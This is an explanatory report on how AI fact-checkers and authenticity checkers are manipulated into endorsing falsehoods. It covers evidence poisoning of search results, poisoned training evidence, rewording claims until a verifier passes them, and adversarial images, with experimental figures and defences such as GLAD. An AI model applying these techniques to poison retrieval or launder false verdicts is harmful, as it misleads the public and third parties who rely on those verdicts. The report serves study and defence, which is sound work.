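# When AI verifiers are manipulated into vouching for falsehoods

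## What an AI verifier does and what its endorsement is worth

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines a claim, a file or an identity and issues a judgement that others rely on. In 2026 people ask such systems whether a rumour is true, whether a photograph is genuine and whether a news site is trustworthy. A favourable judgement is an *endorsement*. The *relying party* is the person or program that acts on the endorsement without repeating the check, such as a reader who forwards a story because a chatbot confirmed it, or a moderation program that leaves a picture up because a detector passed it. The *adversary* wants people to believe a particular falsehood and wants the verifier to vouch for it.

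Relying on a third party to vouch for something is older than AI. Web browsers rely on organisations called certificate authorities to confirm that a website belongs to whoever its address indicates. Attackers have broken into some of these organisations and deceived others, and engineers have added safeguards in response over three decades. AI verifiers now play a similar role with few of those safeguards.

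### Verifiers in use in 2026

The most visible AI verifier is a chatbot inside a social network. On X, formerly Twitter, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually answers within seconds. Its answer appears in the conversation itself, where other users see it (*Asking Grok*, 2026), so the people who rely on it include some who never asked.

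Grok endorses claims far more often than human fact-checkers do. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected requests for verification from January and February 2026 and found 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a plain true or false verdict. Grok called 51.4% of them true. According to figures they cite, two American fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Snopes, give ratings of True or Mostly True in 11% and 29% of their articles, respectively. Community Notes, the programme through which X's users attach corrections to posts, never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. Someone who wants an official-looking "true" verdict on a post therefore has few sources other than an AI verifier.

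Other verifiers are pipelines, programs that run a fixed series of steps. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design. The program picks out a claim worth checking and searches for relevant documents. A model then compares the claim with the documents and labels it, typically as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and some systems then write a justification. DEFAME, an open-source example, can also search by image and estimate where a photograph was taken, and it repeats the cycle up to three times if it lacks enough evidence. Some pipelines are already used in public. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluates one that searches the web and X for evidence and then writes Community Notes.

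Tools that check whether media is authentic use one of two methods. A detector looks for traces of generation or editing in the image or sound and returns a score. A provenance checker reads a signed record of where the file came from and does not examine the image or sound. People occasionally ask general chatbots to judge media too. In Wack and Warren's sample, about 5% of the requests that Grok answered concerned the authenticity of an image or video, while nearly 90% concerned a statement of fact.

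Estimates of how many people check claims this way depend on the question asked, and narrower questions produce lower figures. The broadest current figure comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 US adults, of whom 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. In an October survey by the Pew Research Center, 8% of US adults were using chatbots to learn about the midterm elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of that group, 71%, or about 6% of all adults, used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Across 45 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that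 a third of those who get news from chatbots ask them to assess a source's reliability. Since 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, that is roughly 3% of everyone surveyed.

These surveys don't measure how often each person checks, so traffic on X gives a better idea of volume. Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests were a 10% sample of the replies to posts that tagged Grok with one of a few stock English phrases, which implies about 8,000 such requests a day. Perhaps a quarter were jokes or jabs at the poster. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival answer engine, between February and September 2025, though Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275 from the same study. These requests were 7.6% of all the messages users sent the two bots on X. The news site Indicator reports that "@grok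 is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

### Error, capture and laundering

AI verifiers make mistakes even when no one is manipulating them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January on ten false claims then circulating online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Newer models may do better, though a perfect score is hard to define. Wack and Warren cite a test in which Grok-3, an older model, agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 59.3%. These are ordinary errors, which occur on whichever claims happen to confuse the system rather than on claims someone has chosen.

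*Capture* is an adversary's ability to choose some of a verifier's endorsements through the evidence the verifier finds, the inputs it receives or the people who operate it. From the outside, capture can look identical to ordinary error. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a chatbot backing a false story involving Sir Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, with links to fake news articles. This was capture if whoever wrote the articles meant the chatbot to find them, but an ordinary error if the writer only wanted clicks from human readers.

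The adversary's next step is *laundering*, which means passing a falsehood through a trusted verifier so that people believe it on the verifier's authority. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) gives the example of someone who claims that yesterday's earthquake was artificial, rewords and resubmits the claim until a fact-checking system happens to return "true", then posts it with the verdict attached. Laundering does not always require capture, because an adversary can also publicise a chance error that somebody else noticed. Capture does little harm without laundering, because people have to see a false endorsement to be persuaded by it.

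Yajima and colleagues similarly separate accidents from attacks, listing 17 risks under normal use and 15 under attack. They say the resulting harm can fall on the system's own users, people who see a verdict that a user has posted on social media, and third parties whom the verdict defames. Oddly, they list over-confidence in the system only under normal use, although attackers depend on it at least as much. They derived their lists from theoretical analysis and do not estimate how often any of these risks occurs.

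Even a verifier that tries to tell its users the truth can be manipulated, because its verdict also depends on the wording of the claim, the documents its search returns, and the operator's instructions. However carefully it weighs the evidence, it will endorse a falsehood if an adversary has supplied enough of that evidence.

AI verifiers depend on the evidence available to them even when nobody is attacking. A Stanford-led study tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Its main finding, reported in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, is that the models do better when given good evidence. Full Fact saw the same effect on a small scale. After it published its own articles, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used them to correct an earlier mistake about AI-generated images of Earth,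 while two other Gemini models continued to give incorrect information. If a fact-checker can improve a system's answers by publishing a good page, anyone else who can publish a page can influence those answers too.

Honesty can make a verifier a better target, because people trust honest verifiers and an adversary benefits only from an endorsement that people believe. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users, so trust is higher among the people who see the answers. It is less clear how many of them check the sources. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, but only 9% in those countries used chatbots for news, so that is roughly four in ten users. On X, Grok's answers often have no source to click. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of them named or linked a source,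 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict.

### What an endorsement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much an adversary can gain from an endorsement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a relying party meets 1,000 doubtful claims, of which 200 are true. Before any check, each claim has a 0.2 probability of being true. The verifier endorses 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, which makes 180 correct endorsements and 80 mistaken ones. An endorsement therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.2 to 180 / (180 + 80), or about 0.69.

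Now suppose that the false claims come from an adversary who can get 60% of them endorsed, while true claims are endorsed at the same rate as before. The verifier then endorses 180 true claims and 480 false ones. An endorsement with the same wording as before is now worth very little, because an endorsed claim is true with probability 180 / 660, or about 0.27.

| Share of false claims that the verifier endorses | False endorsements per 1,000 claims | Probability that an endorsed claim is true |
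|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 240 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 480 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 720 | 0.20 |

At 90%, the verifier endorses true and false claims equally often, so its verdict carries no information. A relying party who knew about the adversary would discount the endorsement, but one who didn't would still assign a probability of 0.69 to a claim that deserves 0.27, and laundering exploits that gap.

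Achieving a 60% chance of getting a false claim endorsed need not take much skill. If a verifier wrongly endorses a false claim one time in ten, and each rewording gets an independent chance, nine attempts give a 61% chance of at least one endorsement. Real verdicts on similar wordings are not independent, so the number of attempts needed could be much higher or lower. Whoever relies on the endorsement sees only the attempt that worked, not the ones that failed.

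Average accuracy would barely reflect any of this. In the first case, the verifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 claims. If the adversary pushes just eight of the 800 false claims, with the same 60% success rate, accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%, a change that most tests would miss. A benchmark built from ordinary claims would not contain those eight, so measured accuracy would stay at 90%. Accuracy on a typical mix of cases does not measure resistance to someone who picks the cases. If anything, higher average accuracy makes a false endorsement more valuable to the adversary. If the verifier were right 99% of the time on both true and false claims, an unsuspecting relying party would give an endorsed claim a 0.96 probability of being true.

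Comparing one verifier with another does not settle the matter either. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model re-check a sample of Grok's verdicts. Of the claims that Grok had called true and the Perplexity model could resolve, the two agreed on 84.2%. This is fair evidence that Grok does not simply agree with every user, but weaker evidence against capture, because two systems that search the same web can find the same planted page.

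### How the web vouches for identity

The certificate system relies on a few tools that appear in most proposals for making AI verdicts accountable. The simplest is the *hash*, a short string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies exactly which file someone means, but it doesn't show whether the contents are true.

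A *digital signature* ties a file to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, they use the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. Media provenance checkers rely on these signatures. Under an industry standard called C2PA, a *content credential* is a signed record, attached to a media file, of how the file was made. The signature shows who signed the record, but the record can still be false.

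A signature doesn't show who owns the key that made it. A browser that receives a public key from a site presenting itself as a bank has to know that the key is really the bank's. It relies on a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular web address until a particular date. A *certificate authority*, or CA, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature, the address and the date, and the site proves that it holds the matching private key. This happens before the page loads, and few users notice it.

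Browser and operating-system makers such as Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their software trusts. Each keeps a *root programme*, which is a list of trusted CAs and the rules for staying on it. With few exceptions, a CA on the list can sign a certificate for any address on the web, so a site's safety depends on CAs that its owner has never dealt with. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, and browsers accepted it.

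A certificate authority and an AI verifier both save people from checking things themselves. People can log in to a bank without phoning it to compare keys, or read Grok's reply about a photograph without tracing the photograph. Either checker can be honest and still vouch for an impostor, and the trust that makes them useful also makes them worth attacking. But a certificate makes one narrow claim in a fixed format and carries its issuer's signature, and the owner of the address can recognise a false one on sight. A chatbot's verdict is prose that may change the next time someone asks, and often nobody can tell at once that it is wrong. The web's repairs were designed for certificates, and how far they can work for chatbot verdicts needs to be tested.

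## Planting false evidence for the verifier to find

An adversary can manipulate a verifier that searches the web through *evidence poisoning*, which means placing false documents where the verifier will retrieve them as evidence. The adversary can do this by publishing a suitable page and waiting, without breaking into the verifier or even contacting it.

### Where a planted document enters

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a new food bill in New Zealand bans gardening. An evidence-based checker splits the claim into sub-questions, such as whether the bill restricts gardening and how the public reacted to it. For each sub-question, it writes search queries, retrieves the few documents that match best, and has a language model answer from them. The model then combines the answers into a verdict and writes a *justification*, a short account of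 the evidence and reasoning behind the verdict. Here the checker rejects the claim, with the justification that the bill puts minor limits on community gardening but leaves people free to grow food for themselves.

A planted document enters at the search step, which ranks documents mainly by how well they match the query and does not check whether they are true. If the document ranks high enough, the model may use it to answer a sub-question, and the false answer then counts towards the verdict like any other. The justification will cite the planted document as evidence, so anyone who reads only the justification will see a claim with a source.

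Subjects with few genuine sources are the easiest to poison. On a well-covered subject, a planted page has to outrank many genuine ones, and the model will probably read some that contradict it. If nobody else has written about the subject, the planted page is the best match by default and nothing contradicts it. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*. A data void can exist even within a well-documented subject, because no one has yet refuted a newly invented claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

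### Fact2Fiction

He and colleagues used an attack they call Fact2Fiction to measure how well planted documents work against DEFAME and another open-source fact-checker, InFact. InFact, which won a 2024 competition for automated fact-checkers, writes its sub-questions at the start and answers them in turn. DEFAME plans as it goes, choosing new searches based on what it has found. The researchers also attacked a simple checker for comparison, which searches for the whole claim without splitting it.

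The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each claim has its own collection of documents from Google Search, about 823 on average. For each system, the researchers kept only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. They added short AI-written passages to each collection and counted how often the verdict flipped from "refuted" to "supported" or the reverse.

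Fact2Fiction flipped 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's by planting about eight documents per claim, equal to 1% of the genuine ones. PoisonedRAG, the strongest earlier attack, flipped 33.5% and 35.8%.

| Checker | PoisonedRAG, 1% planted | Fact2Fiction, 1% planted | PoisonedRAG, 8% planted | Fact2Fiction, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (no splitting) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
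| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

These rates combine false claims the checker came to endorse with true claims it came to reject, so the rate for false claims alone could be higher or lower. Many other verdicts changed without flipping completely, for example to "not enough evidence". If every wrong verdict counts as a success, the 1% attack succeeded on 55.8% of claims with DEFAME and 65.3% with InFact.

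Eight documents among more than 800 can have this large an effect because the checker reads only the top five results of each search. At the 1% level, planted documents made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved and only 25.4% of what InFact retrieved, yet slightly more of InFact's verdicts flipped. An adversary therefore doesn't need to fill most of the search results.

Splitting the claim into sub-questions helped against PoisonedRAG because that attack aims every planted document at the claim as a whole. He and colleagues give the example of a letter in which the actor Sean Connery supposedly refused to appear in an Apple advertisement. PoisonedRAG produces documents confirming that Connery wrote it. But one of the checker's sub-questions is what kind of source first published the story, and searching for that leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. The planted documents don't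 address that sub-question, so the checker can still find the genuine answer, which shows that the letter is a hoax.

InFact and DEFAME were protected in different ways. At the 1% level, PoisonedRAG's documents made up 69.1% of what the simple checker retrieved but only 24.7% of what InFact retrieved, so InFact's separate searches mostly missed them. DEFAME's share was 65.6%, nearly as high as the simple checker's, but it still resisted better, so its advantage must have come from how it weighed the documents.

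Fact2Fiction gets around splitting by guessing the sub-questions and planting documents for each one. Before planting them, the attacker submits the claim and reads why the checker rejected it. In the gardening example, a document that invents burdens on home gardeners would directly contradict the checker's reason, which a document merely asserting a ban would not do. The justification also shows which sub-questions decided the verdict, so the attacker can concentrate a small number of documents on those.

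Choosing which sub-questions to target mattered more than tailoring the documents to the verifier's justification. When the researchers stopped tailoring the content, the 1% attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 42.4% to 40.9% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 43.4% on InFact. When they instead spread the documents evenly across the sub-questions, it fell to 34.6% and 33.6%, about the same as PoisonedRAG. So when the attacker could plant only a few documents, almost all of Fact2Fiction's advantage came from knowing which parts of the claim to attack. The advantage shrank at the 8% level, where the attacker had enough documents to cover every part. Whether verifiers should publish their reasons at all is a harder question, since honest readers need them too.

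The researchers tried three defences at the 1% level. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the flip rate to 39.4% on both systems. Sorting the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity and discarding the more tightly packed group, on the assumption that planted documents resemble one another, lowered it to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact. The third defence was meant to detect unnatural text by using a language model to score how predictable each document is, but the planted documents read so naturally that their scores largely overlapped with those of genuine ones. He and colleagues call current defences ineffective. This seems too harsh on the grouping method, which prevented about four in ten of the flips. Still, an attack that works a quarter of the time is useful to an adversary who can choose among many claims.

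The headline rates also depend heavily on the model. For those rates, both checkers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The 1% attack flipped only 24.4% of verdicts when DEFAME ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 25.5% when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The 8% attack still flipped about 46% on each. A better model also helps the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted documents and the checker ran on GPT-4o-mini, the 1% attack flipped 50.9% of verdicts.

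### Tests on newer models

The closest tests on models from 2026 involve related tasks rather than true-or-false verdicts. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They planted one to three pages promoting a particular product or service at or near the top of ten search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the promoted product or service in none of 264 attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% of them and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

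Success rates varied widely with the kind of page planted. Instructions to the model hidden in a page's code worked only 0.3% of the time on average across the 13 models. A page posing as a respectable institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, three pages that seemed to agree independently 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another 37.2%. Chen and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to refuse suspicious instructions, but that the more successful pages only supply evidence.

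With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three, when the pages appeared to come from different sources. Extra copies of the same source made almost no difference. Apparent independence is easy to fake, since one person can run three websites. A careful human fact-checker would also look for it, which makes it hard to train verifiers to resist this kind of attack.

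A model that is rarely fooled on one task may still be fooled on another. In ten further tests, models were asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on a user's behalf. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly all the product attacks, recommended the invented add-on all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but without an attack it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as unsafe or non-existent in eight of the ten cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models rely more on what they learned in training than on what they find. That would protect them on familiar subjects but not on new ones, where data voids are most common.

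Some models respond to poisoned evidence by declining to answer. In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a study of general question-answering, gpt-5-mini mostly abstained under attack, while older open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often repeated the planted answer. Abstention is useless to an adversary who wants an endorsement, but it greatly helps one who only wants to keep a true claim from being confirmed.

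Doing more research does not necessarily make a system safer. "Deep research" agents run many searches over several stages and then write a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave such agents 100 research tasks and planted documents in the search results to support a specific false conclusion. Without the planted documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports reached it, across two open-source agents that each ran on three models. Adding up to four more documents raised the average by only a few percentage points.

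Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access check each candidate document separately, and they kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of these models then ran the agents, so a model that correctly rejected a document when checking it alone could still adopt its conclusion when it met the same material in the middle of a long task. When planted material appeared at the start of the research, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. This rose to 85.5% when the material appeared just before the agent wrote the report, because the agent then had little opportunity to find anything that contradicted it.

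Presentation also influenced the agents. Documents styled as research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time and those styled as social media posts 37.5%, although both supported the same conclusion. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one planted document and 54% when given three. Those figures may overstate the risk from the open web, because the researchers couldn't alter Google's search results and supplied the documents as local sources instead. A system might reasonably trust files from its user more than pages it finds itself.

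Asking the agents to be careful helped unevenly. With no defence, one of the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling it to treat everything as unverified until corroborated lowered the rate to 37% to 57%. When a second agent instead checked the finished report claim by claim, the rate was 20% to 58%. With both defences, it was 15% for the best model but 62% for the worst, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

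### Poisoned training examples and GLAD

Planted evidence can also harm a checker earlier, during training. Some checkers use a small model that developers train on thousands of claims, each with retrieved evidence and a correct label. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated such training evidence in two benchmarks, RAWFC, which has three possible labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. They generated five false sentences for each training claim. These sentences were only 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but they made up as much as 35.2% of the evidence that the search step retrieved for the training claims.

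Their main measure was F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a checker applies a label wrongly or fails to apply it where it belongs. The worst relative loss was 46.9%, on LIAR-RAW, where the score fell from 0.28 to 0.15. That figure comes from a single training run, but averages over five runs in a related set-up showed losses of 48% and 50%, so it was probably not a fluke. On RAWFC the worst loss was 15.2%. The checker was weak on LIAR-RAW even without contamination, and with six labels to choose from, a small shift in its judgement is enough to put a claim in the wrong category.

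The researchers contaminated only the training evidence and left the test evidence clean. These losses occurred because the checker had learned from examples in which evidence and labels no longer matched. That is a concern for developers who train on text from the web, but the result is a poor guide to what happens when a checker finds a planted page during a live search.

To counter the contamination, the researchers built a filter called GLAD, which retrieves 20 sentences for a claim and scores each one in two ways. One score measures how close the sentence is in meaning to the other 19, on the assumption that genuine sentences will agree with one another. The other checks whether its vocabulary fits the largest group of sentences. GLAD adds the two scores and passes the ten least suspicious sentences to the checker. Filtering by vocabulary alone often made matters worse because it mostly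 discarded genuine evidence, but combining the two scores worked better than using meaning alone.

GLAD caught 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. On LIAR-RAW it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1, and on RAWFC it recovered 72% with one search model and essentially all of it with another. An older filter, RAGDefender, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences, although its developers had reported 94% against cruder attacks. GLAD had almost no effect on uncontaminated evidence, so an operator could leave it on all the time.

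Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary knew nothing about GLAD and that a single model wrote all the false sentences. An adversary who did know about GLAD could write sentences that blend in with the genuine ones. GLAD also needs most of the retrieved sentences to be genuine, however the false ones are written, because it treats whatever the majority have in common as genuine. In the Fact2Fiction experiment, nearly two-thirds of what DEFAME retrieved was planted. Under those conditions, GLAD would tend to discard the genuine evidence and keep the planted material.

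The grouping defence in the Fact2Fiction tests relies on the opposite assumption, that the most similar documents are the planted ones. Each assumption holds in some circumstances, but an operator would need to know roughly how much of the evidence was false to choose between them. In a data void, most or all of the retrieved documents may be planted, so a filter that only compares them with one another cannot recover the truth. Doing so would require an independent reason to trust one source over another.

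### False pages and disguised advocacy on the live web

In all the experiments so far, the researchers placed the false documents within the system's reach themselves. They measured what happens after a page gets into the results, but not how hard it is to get one there. Cases on the live web suggest it can be very easy.

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The subject was a nearly perfect data void, since nobody else had any reason to write about it. The stunt was harmless, but the same method would work for an invented award or an unknown company's safety record.

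In June 2026 a rabies hoax from Reddit appeared in the AI answers of the search engine DuckDuckGo. Rabies is thoroughly documented, but medical sites rarely address a particular invented detail, so a search for that detail will favour the post that contains it.

Adversaries can also falsely attribute a story to a real publication. NPR describes a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had never reported this, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video. When researchers asked Meta AI about the claim, it attributed the story to *Le Point* and summarised it. Its warning that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph.

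Unlike the previous three cases, one from the 2026 US midterm elections did not depend on false statements. NPR's reporter asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten such sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive race. The ten belong to a larger group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified.

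NPR could not establish who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates the sites promote denied involvement, and McCann did not respond. ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting them, Huo reports, so a search-based system can keep such sites out of its answers.

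The Beacon's stories may be entirely accurate, and McCann may even have the most detailed affordability plan in the race. But the sites conceal that they are advocacy, and most readers who knew this would discount the stories and wonder what they left out. This is undisclosed advocacy rather than evidence poisoning in the strict sense, and checking the stories' facts would not expose it. A verifier would have to notice that an apparent newspaper covers only one politician. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it would be ethical to disclose the funding, or at least to indicate "that this is a linked effort".

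In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian disinformation network whose 167 websites also posed as local news outlets. A verifier that only checked individual statements would catch at most the Russian network, but one that blocked every site posing as a local newspaper would catch both.

True, undisguised documents can also lead to false answers. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one they asked a search agent. For example, an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture might find a correct statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, such documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at worst. In one combination, accuracy rose by nine points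 because the model used the related fact as a clue.

These effects are much smaller than those of false documents, but filters that look for falsehoods would not help, because the documents are true. One model gave the neighbouring answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%, when told to state exactly what each document supports before using it. An adversary could exploit the remaining weakness by, for example, publishing a genuine casualty figure for one battle in a document that readily turns up in searches about another.

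### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt at evidence poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the operators are writing for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false stories from the network in about 33% of 450 answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that the four chatbots they tested had repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers. They attributed these answers to a shortage of reliable sources about certain subjects and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the chatbots.

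The two groups used different prompts. NewsGuard presented each false story to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. A chatbot that complies with the last kind of request helps a propagandist, but it doesn't vouch for the story to someone who doubts it. A figure that includes such requests will therefore overstate how often honest users receive a false endorsement.

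The studies are much closer on how often the network's pages reached the chatbots' answers. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers, or 12%, linked to a false story on a Pravda site. In the academic study, 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, and most of those answers included a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The main disagreement is therefore about how often the chatbots then repeat the pages' claims as true.

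A newer test falls between these extremes. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and the remaining quarter included both muddled answers and complete failures. They were less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a false story entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

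The chatbots and summaries also cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates broadly similar to ordinary search results. The rates would probably be higher if the Pravda network or its imitators were especially good at getting into AI systems. These sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded, which suggests they may make Claude more likely to fail when they are cited. But stories with few reliable sources would produce the same pattern, because searching for them returns more state media and less that contradicts the story.

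On this evidence, missing sources explain the chatbots' errors better than the volume of Russian articles does. An adversary can still exploit this by finding a data void, or creating one with an invented story that nobody has had time to refute, and then filling it. Blocking the Pravda sites would remove their pages but leave the void open to other publishers, whereas a reliable page on the subject would give the verifier evidence against false claims from any of them.

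## Altering the claim or the image that the verifier judges

Even without planting evidence, an adversary can change the claim or image that the verifier judges. Rewording a false claim may change the verdict, and so may turning an image into an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a model perceives something other than what a person sees. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade, mostly as curiosities, such as a picture of a panda that a model labels as a gibbon. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial examples have become a practical danger because people now ask models about pictures and believe the answers.

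### What control over perception can achieve

Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of authority that depend on a model's good reputation and that an adversary can exploit. A model has *epistemic authority* when people believe what it tells them, and an adversary can use this to spread a false story. It has *compliance authority* when a platform takes the fact that the model handled an image, instead of refusing it, as a sign that the image breaks no rules. An adversary can use this to get banned pictures past a filter.

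In these attacks, the model answers honestly about what it perceives, but the viewer sees a different picture and assumes the answer is about that one. The model is not lying or breaking its rules, so training it to be more honest or to refuse more requests does not fix this mismatch.

A model that accepts images converts each one into a long list of numbers that represents its content. To carry out the attack, the adversary runs a freely available image model and makes small changes to a picture until its numbers resemble those of a different picture or of a phrase. Image models tend to learn similar representations, so the altered picture often misleads commercial systems too, even though the adversary knows nothing about their design. The technique has been public since 2016. Zhang and colleagues chose not to improve on it because they wanted to know how much an attacker could do with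 the simplest method.

To find the limits of such attacks, the paper considers an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, called a *perception oracle*. This attacker shows one image to the viewer and another to the model, and in some settings also writes the question. The model then answers honestly about the image it received.

Even this attacker cannot make the model say just anything, because they control what the model thinks it is looking at but not what it can learn elsewhere. Suppose someone asks a model with access to live news who died today. No picture would lead it to honestly answer "Elon Musk", because it can search for reports of his death and will find none. Verdicts that depend on the picture alone are therefore the most vulnerable.

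### Eight photographs and a medicine package

The main test of false verdicts used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 Moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Zhang and colleagues altered each photograph so that the numbers representing it resembled those representing the phrase "fake news". They then asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic, which gave 40 answers per model.

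| Model | Answers that called the altered photograph fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the wrong answer at least once in five attempts, and one wrong answer is enough for an adversary who wants a screenshot of a false verdict.

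These rates are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues give no rate for the untouched originals, so some of the answers may reflect ordinary mistakes. The models may also have detected the tampering. When a user asked whether the event in the Apollo 11 photograph was real, ChatGPT replied that the image appeared altered or synthetic. The file had indeed been altered, although the Moon landing was real. In a separate test, models that saw an original beside its altered copy could identify the copy, because the changes leave visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore have come from detecting the tampering rather than from the effect the researchers intended. Adding equally strong random noise to the same photographs would have helped to separate the two explanations.

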